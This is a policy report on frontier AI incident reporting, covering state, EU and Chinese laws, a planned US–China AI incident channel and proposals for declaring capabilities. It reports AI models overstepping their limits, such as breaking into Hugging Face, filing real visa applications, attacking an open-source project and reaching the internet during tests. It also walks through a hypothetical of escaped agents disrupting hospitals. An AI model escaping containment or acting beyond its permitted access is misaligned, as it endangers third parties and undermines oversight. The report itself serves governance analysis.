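| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Cyberspace authorities, plus police for critical infrastructure |
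| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other laws |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information | No duty to publish |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Both set a high bar, defining a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).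 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that has not signed must still report, but it can dispute what counts as undue delay.

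China has the shortest deadlines for reporting incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, central government bodies have two for the networks they run, and everyone else has four, according to the English translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. A company that cannot yet judge the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. The law firm CMS explains in *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* that companies must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels.

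But these rules were written for hacked or failing networks, and they fit AI poorly. Under them, a company assesses incidents that involve its own systems, so a Chinese developer whose model attacked a foreign firm might not have to report it. Under a separate September 2025 guide from the standards committee TC260, AI services should notify regulators of significant incidents. The guide covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on models, but not loss of control, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes loss of control among its principles, but it is guidance, not law. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security was still calling for a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026.

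The deadlines are also hard to compare because they start running at different points. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from when the developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company there can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion, as a health ministry can under the International Health Regulations. Under the EU code, the deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face break-in, that was days after the victim had noticed the attack.

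Neither American law requires the reporting form to include the date the company discovered the incident. They require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official reading a form with only this information could not tell whether the company had met the reporting deadline, but could if the form also gave the date of discovery.

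### Reports on capabilities

Developers also have to report on what their models can do, which gives a government some of the information it would need for a declaration. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

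Some dangerous models never reach the public, so SB 53 also covers internal use. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. New York will require its own office to agree to the change.

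Nobody has to check these summaries against the models. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but it gives no official the power to test a model. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the full version for five years. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026, so it could compare a company's account with its own results.

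China's incident rules do not cover capabilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report illegal content, but a model may be able to help with a weapon without having produced any such content.

### The federal framework in Washington

The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026)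 argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Early access could make the government less dependent on what companies tell it, because its own experts could test the models. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer thinking of reporting a dangerous capability now knows that officials can take its product off the market.

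In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed forms on a live government website, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It did not yet have a process for receiving the reports. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing one. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them.

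A federal process could eventually replace the state ones. SB 53 lets California accept a company's compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, even if the company then sends California nothing. New York would still require copies of what the company sends the federal government.

### Four incidents from 2026

| Event | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | When a government was told | When the public was told |
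|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test | By July | Hugging Face, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests | EU authorities: date unknown. US federal agencies: unclear | July |
| A model that Anthropic is testing files 20 real visa applications | May and August | Unknown | The US government: date unknown | October |
| A model attacks a real software project during a British government test | July | Date unknown | The tester was part of the British government | Full accounts in October |
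| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | By 20 September | By 20 September | Unknown | OpenAI's account in November |

The model filed the visa applications because a practice version of a form failed to load and it found the real one. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions. At least four months passed between the first applications and the public disclosure. The model filed more in August, so Anthropic had probably either not noticed the May applications or not fixed the cause.

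In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked an open-source project whose maintainers had no part in the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. Because a government body ran the test, the British government did not need a company to tell it about the incident. The institute and Anthropic still published their full accounts only two to four months later, although in August the press had reported on what was probably the same test.

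OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after the research model got online. Its account appeared in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), six to ten weeks after the pause began. By then the company had cut off live internet access for frontier training.

These are delays in telling the public, which matter less to other states than delays in telling governments. For the three incidents at companies, the dates of any official notice are missing, so outsiders can't work out how long the developers took to tell their governments. Outbreak researchers could measure such delays because WHO kept dated records. California's yearly incident report, which starts in 2027, will combine the cases and remove names, but the state could still publish the typical delay.

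The laws seem to have compelled few of these disclosures. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The British test and the visa applications probably fell below it too, since nobody was hurt and neither model is known to have deceived its developer. Too little is public about the September incident to tell whether it met the threshold.

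Even in Europe, where OpenAI did notify the authorities, it is unclear whether the law required it to. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this puts the escapes beyond the law's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a model inside another company's servers counts as being tested there, since nobody had meant to do so. By the time of that article, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

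### Near misses and confidential collectors

All four incidents were closer to warnings than to disasters. Safety engineers use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and most AI reporting laws don't cover them.

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly cleared a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report near misses, but few trusted an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

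NASA removes names from the reports it receives before sharing what it has learned. The FAA generally does not punish a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in the incident reporting systems of nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points, including who reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and who learns the reporter's name. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. For example, people are reluctant to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need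 a separate system for each purpose.

They also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. One study they cite estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added detail to another 7%. In AI, a cloud provider or the victim of an attack may know something that the developer doesn't. SB 53 allows members of the public to report incidents, but it requires officials to review only developers' reports.

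The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made a mistake. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an anonymous report of a model's unusual escape might still identify the company. Pilots also report their own errors, whereas an AI engineer would often be reporting their employer's.

A body that collects developers' reports in confidence could still help. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has technical staff and does not regulate AI companies. The White House instead chose a defence official to design the reporting process, and developers may expect a defence department to want to know about a dangerous capability for reasons other than safety.

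### Do penalties discourage candour?

A fine for staying silent makes reporting an incident more attractive to a developer, while a fine or lawsuit over the incident itself makes reporting less attractive.

California's fines for failing to report are very small. In the earlier model of outbreak reporting, a government that would gain no aid by reporting does so only if its chance of being found out exceeds *T*/(*T* + *S*), where *T* is the loss from disclosure and *S* is the penalty for hiding. The same formula can describe a company. For example, a developer with yearly revenue of $5 billion might lose $50 million in business if an incident became public, so *T* would be $50 million.

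| Maximum penalty for hiding a reportable incident | Reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 98% |
| New York, repeat violation, $3 million | 94% |
| European Union, 3% of turnover, $150 million | 25% |

These figures assume that the law covers the incident and that regulators always impose the maximum penalty once they find out, which makes all three laws look stronger than they are. Even under these assumptions, a $1 million fine would hardly affect a purely financial decision by a company of this size. The fine may matter mainly because company lawyers don't like to advise breaking a law.

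Companies have more to fear from the consequences of an honest report. SB 53 also fines a developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, and a truthful account of an incident could prove that it failed to do so. The law exempts reports from public-records requests but does not stop the attorney general from using them as evidence. In Europe, both companies that may face formal investigations had disclosed the escapes themselves. Other developers could conclude that disclosure makes an investigation more likely, although OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its incident secret, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

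China's cybersecurity rules deal with this problem more directly. A company that took proper precautions, reported in time and limited the damage may get a reduced penalty or none. If late, false or incomplete reports cause serious harm, both the company and the people responsible face heavier punishment.

The argument against relying on voluntary reports is that companies will disclose what suits them. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the firms that rogue agents had breached, and government testers. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the visa applications, but outsiders cannot tell which incidents other companies chose not to report. Companies also set the limits of their own investigations. GovAI found that these voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. The EU's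 rules do not require an independent investigation.

The case for compulsory reporting is stronger for serious events, including escapes that hurt nobody. The duty would have to be broader than California's is now, or reporting most warnings like those of 2026 would remain optional. Compulsion makes companies less candid, but regulators could reduce this effect by agreeing not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it. They would still be free to act on evidence from elsewhere. A voluntary, confidential channel is better suited to minor mistakes and near misses by individual staff. Aviation uses both kinds of reporting, and its voluntary part can be lenient because airlines can't hide a crash.

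### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what their company leaves out. Insiders exposed much of the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and an army surgeon revealed that Beijing's SARS figures were false. According to a California State Assembly analysis, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter in June 2024 complaining that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

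SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who reported, and report to directors every quarter. An employee who sues has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to meet a demanding standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

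SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Contractors and most other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also have good reason to believe that the company broke SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The OpenAI staff who saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in might have struggled to meet that test, since a model misbehaving in a trial is weak evidence of a danger on the scale of 50 deaths. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

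The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. In some circumstances it also protects people who go to the press. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. China's incident rules encourage individuals to report and provide a hotline, but do not mention retaliation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules.

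## The US–China channel for AI incidents

A developer's report to its own government doesn't help anyone abroad until that government passes it on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that changed when Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, alarmed both governments.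 Days before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had in other fields.

After that summit, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The wait was about four months. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the September meeting as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

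Economic officials discussed early warnings in New York just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent then announced that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line. Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, its spokesperson pointed to an earlier statement on the trade talks and suggested asking the responsible department. The ministry confirmed the channel two days later.

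Each government published its own text, and the table compares the two. The US text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

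| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They "agreed to establish" one "for SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one "for AI incidents" |

The US and Chinese texts agree that the two countries will set up a channel, but neither government claimed to have done so yet. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference probably matters little, though an official looking for a reason to stay silent could argue that a modest model isn't superintelligent.

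China's enthusiasm seems real but limited. On 28 September its foreign ministry welcomed further talks with Washington but insisted that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of it.

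In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported outcomes did not include opening the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

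### What no public document specifies

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had published almost nothing about how the channel would work. No later document seems to have provided the missing details.

| What a working channel needs | Closest thing to a public answer |
|---|---|
| A trigger | Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models |
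| An operator on each side | None, though Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng have led the talks |
| A deadline | Bessent spoke of prompt warnings |
| Agreed content | None |
| A duty to answer | None |

Bessent's trigger leaves unclear which government must give the warning. If criminals in China use a copy of an American model to attack a bank in Singapore, neither Washington nor Beijing may know about it. A rule based on the model's origin would make Washington responsible for the warning, while a rule based on the users' location would make Beijing responsible. The negotiators could require a warning from whichever government learns first, but then neither could show that the other had broken the rule.

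It also matters who operates the channel, because the officials who negotiated it may not be able to judge an incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. The United States has the added problem that its senior officials change with each administration.

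### Two designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two designs that would fill some of these gaps. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, July 2026) proposes a voluntary line for sharing urgent technical facts. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

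The proposed channel would cover only dangers that both governments share, such as loss of control, theft of a model by outsiders and misuse by non-state groups. Intelligence exchanges, arguments over who was to blame and attacks that clearly come from a government would be handled elsewhere.

Under the proposal, the State Department would host the American side of the line, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models from the leading American laboratories. China's foreign ministry would host the other side, working with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would also use the line regularly between emergencies.

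Under this definition, the channel could have gone unused throughout 2026. The Hugging Face break-in needed no large-scale response. OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, with no evidence that it saw patients' records. That incident would probably not have met the definition either. The routine exchanges could cover such near misses, but only if the governments agreed to put them on the agenda.

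Godek and Elmgren's September paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Under that 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. In the AI forum, the two countries would write shared definitions, routinely exchange information, draw up notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

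The two proposals complement each other because a notification line needs the definitions that the forum would write. The reviews may be even more valuable because they would let the recipient compare the first notice with what investigators later learned. No other step in either design comes close to testing whether a notice was true.

### Why voluntary, and does it fail in a crisis?

Elmgren and Koh prefer a voluntary channel mainly because they think the two governments would accept it. It would impose no enforceable commitments, cost little and give neither side an advantage. They worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms, but a government that sees the channel as useful to itself has less reason to bargain over it. They also don't want to wait for both countries to build good domestic reporting systems, because AI risks are growing quickly.

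A government can ignore a voluntary channel when it is most needed, and its proponents' own account of earlier US–China links supports this objection.

| Event | What happened to the link |
|---|---|
| 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
| 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline went unanswered |
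| 2022, the speaker of the US House of Representatives visits Taiwan | China left the defence telephone line dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| 2023, a Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China left the defence line dormant |

The defence line also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so even when it works as intended, it would be of little use in a fast-moving AI incident.

This record is poor, but it covers only four cases, and people remember failed calls better than successful ones. It also doesn't show that a binding duty would have worked better. Nobody could have forced Beijing to answer the phone in 1999, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites despite a binding agreement.

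The cases cast doubt on two parts of the designs. Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because military contacts are more exposed to political disputes, but the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected political leaders, so civilian control does not guarantee a response. Godek and Elmgren write that the maritime talks and similar mechanisms show the two countries can sustain dialogue, but China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 over the Taiwan visit, and they did not resume until April 2024.

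A written notice might be more likely than a telephone call to get through during a crisis. An official who answers a call has to speak for the government, perhaps before its leaders have decided what to say, while a duty officer can receive a written message without replying. When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, its explanation was that its planners had misidentified the building. A written channel could have delivered that explanation the same night, although many people in China still don't believe it.

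The governments could also keep notifications voluntary while requiring each side to acknowledge any message within, say, an hour. An acknowledgement gives away nothing, and a missing one would be easy to notice. Regular test messages would show whether anyone was on duty, as PAHO's test emails to national health offices do.

### Routine messages between Washington and Moscow

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, are the usual model for a channel between adversaries. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the two centres are open around the clock but warns against copying their limitations. They mostly exchange routine written notices in agreed formats. For example, one side might announce that it will test a long-range missile within the next few days and say where it expects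 the missile to land.

Under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or roughly six a day. Staff on each side therefore knew that the line worked and could recognise an unusual message.

Political conflict disrupted even routine notices. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices it required, and the United States later withheld some of its own. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. But when Russia suspended its participation, it promised to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries have a strong interest in those notices because a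 surprise launch could look like the start of a war.

The centres have been used less for accusations. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents as well. American newspapers reported that the Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US election, and that the reply was noncommittal. The centres gave the United States a way to deliver the warning, but no way to make Russia admit anything.

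AI has no obvious equivalent of six missile notices a day. The closest might be advance notice of a large test whose traffic foreign network operators could detect, along with new contact details and reports of minor incidents. These notices would also be harder to check, since satellites can detect a missile launch but not most of what happens inside an AI company.

### A hospital incident, hour by hour

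Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them escape and start interfering with hospital computers in China, without anyone having intended it. The channel exists and both sides have staff on duty.

| Hour | In China | In the United States | Through the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospitals in one province lose access to laboratory results | Staff believe the test is going as planned | Nothing |
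| 2 | Officials count 30 affected hospitals and trace the traffic to rented American servers | Staff notice strange connections | Nothing |
| 3 | Security officials ask whether this is an American attack | The company stops the test | Nothing |
| 5 | Hospitals send ambulances elsewhere | The company matches its logs to the hospitals and calls the government | Nothing |
| 6 | The duty officer acknowledges the notice | Officials start asking every relevant agency whether it was involved | A first notice, with addresses to block |
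| 8 | Four hospitals are still under attack | The company searches for surviving copies of the agents | China reports which systems are still failing |
| 12 | Services begin to return | The company shuts down a copy on a rented server | A second notice, with repair instructions |
| 24 | Officials count the damage | The company preserves its records | The two sides arrange a review |

The first notice can go out at hour 6 only if the developer is fast and cooperative. If the company discovered the incident at hour 5 and then used all 24 hours that California allows when lives are at risk, Washington would not hear of it until hour 29.

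Even six hours might be too slow for a military system. A group of American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A notification channel could not safely be the main protection against such an incident.

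The first notice should contain only what officials know. At hour 6 they can report that a private company's AI agents are involved and that the company stopped its test at hour 3. They can't yet promise that the attack is over, because copies may be running elsewhere. They also shouldn't promise that no American agency took part in the test until the agencies have replied. If an early assurance turned out to be false, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the rest.

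Most of the useful facts are not very sensitive.

| | Could share | Would probably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| United States | When the agents got out, which addresses to block, what they changed and how to reverse it | The model's weights and design, the purpose of the test, details of the company's security |
| China | When systems failed, how many and of what kind, whether the attack has stopped | Maps of hospital networks, defensive tools, how officials traced the traffic |

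A previously unknown software flaw would be the hardest item to share. If the agents got in through one, describing it would help Chinese hospitals fix it but would also show Chinese hackers how to break into American hospitals that use the same software. Washington could first tell the Chinese hospitals which service to disconnect, then release the details once the software's maker had a patch ready.

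Read literally, Elmgren and Koh's rule that the channel should not deal with attribution would exclude the most valuable sentence in the American notice, which attributes the incident to an American company. They presumably want to keep out accusations but not admissions, so the procedures would need to distinguish between the two.

### When speaking early pays

Washington has reasons to stay silent, since an admission would embarrass the company, invite lawsuits and perhaps give Beijing material for propaganda. Whether silence would be worse than an admission depends on what Beijing would conclude from it. As with Iraq's denials, that conclusion depends on how much more likely Washington would be to stay silent after an attack than after an accident.

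Suppose Beijing has traced the traffic to the United States and thinks there is a 20% chance that the American government ordered the attack. This percentage and those below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a message if it was an attack | Chance of a message if it was an accident | Beijing's estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working channel, and Washington is silent | 5% | 5% | 20% |
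| A trusted channel, and Washington is silent | 5% | 80% | 54% |
| A trusted channel, and Washington sends a notice | 5% | 80% | About 1.5% |

Without a channel, Beijing can infer nothing from Washington's silence, since Washington would probably be silent either way. Once Washington regularly reports accidents, its silence looks much more suspicious. LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Shared criteria would reduce that risk when a government reports an accident, but increase it when a government fails to report one it hasn't noticed.

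The outbreak-reporting model, in which a government that receives no aid reports if *T* < *q*(*T* + *S*), also shows when Washington would gain from reporting. Here *S*, the penalty for hiding the event, is the harm from retaliation multiplied by the chance that Beijing retaliates. For simplicity, suppose that chance equals the probability Beijing assigns to the event being an attack.

Suppose disclosure would cause Washington a loss of 100 (*T*) and Beijing has a 60% chance of tracing the agents (*q*). Disclosure is then worthwhile only if *S* exceeds 67. If Beijing puts the chance of an attack at 20%, retaliation would have to cause a loss of more than 333. At 54%, a loss of about 123 would be enough, but this rises to about 430 if Washington thinks Beijing has only a 30% chance of tracing the agents. Early disclosure is therefore most attractive when the other side can probably trace the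 incident and might respond forcefully.

A trusted channel would also tempt an attacker to describe a deliberate attack as an accident. If attackers sent such notices half the time, a notice would reduce Beijing's estimate of the chance that an incident was deliberate only from 20% to about 14%. Some of the notice's contents would help expose the lie. An attacker who wants to keep disrupting hospitals can't send a list of addresses that would let Beijing stop the disruption. An attacker who has already achieved their aim can send that list, and Beijing would then have to rely on the later review, which would use records that are mostly in American hands.

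## Proposals for states to declare AI capabilities, and ways to check them

The US–China channel would carry news of accidents, but it would not require either government to tell the other what its models can do before an accident happens. No treaty in force requires any state to disclose this. The main proposals for changing that differ in whether states would report hardware, test results or less specific information.

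### From chip counts to general promises

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations a chip carries out, so they measure how much computing goes into a model. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

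*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, uses the same thresholds and describes the procedure in detail. Before a run in the monitored range begins, the state sends an international agency all the training code and an estimate of how much computing the run will use, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must also move any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities it has declared. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

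*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a milder, "conditional" treaty that would let development continue as long as it passes inspection. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. States would then mainly report evaluation results.

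The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, asks for much less. In the text reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format. On incident reports between governments, the signatories only recognise the value of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Each signatory would presumably decide which findings are sensitive. Evidence that a model helps with biological weapons is among the most sensitive, so the published findings would probably include the least information about the capabilities that matter most.

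The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, probably because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text omits the word. No version explains how anyone would verify a government's report. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

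Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China, both of which are G20 members.

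| Proposal | Main things to report | Binding? | Deadline | Who has agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI drafts | Chip clusters and training runs | Yes, for members | 120 days for chips; before the start for runs | Nobody |
| Conditional treaty | Audits of models, security and management | Yes, for members | Would follow the audits | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Capabilities, known risks, non-sensitive test findings | No | None | Six to nine states and about ten companies |
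| Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents | Undecided | None yet | Nobody yet |

### Why a capability is harder to declare than a stockpile

The MIRI treaty text cites arms agreements as precedents, and several of them covered things that people could count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that its members had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. Two competent inspectors counting warheads should arrive at the same total, whereas an AI capability shows only when somebody tests for it.

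Whether a test reveals a dangerous capability depends partly on how many times the laboratory runs it. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack but succeeds in only 2% of attempts. A laboratory that tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while one that tries 200 times has a 98% chance. The two laboratories could therefore honestly declare opposite results. The result also depends on the tools the model is given. A model that fails with only a text box may succeed with a web browser and software for running code. Readers could compare declarations only if each one gave the test, the number of attempts and the tools.

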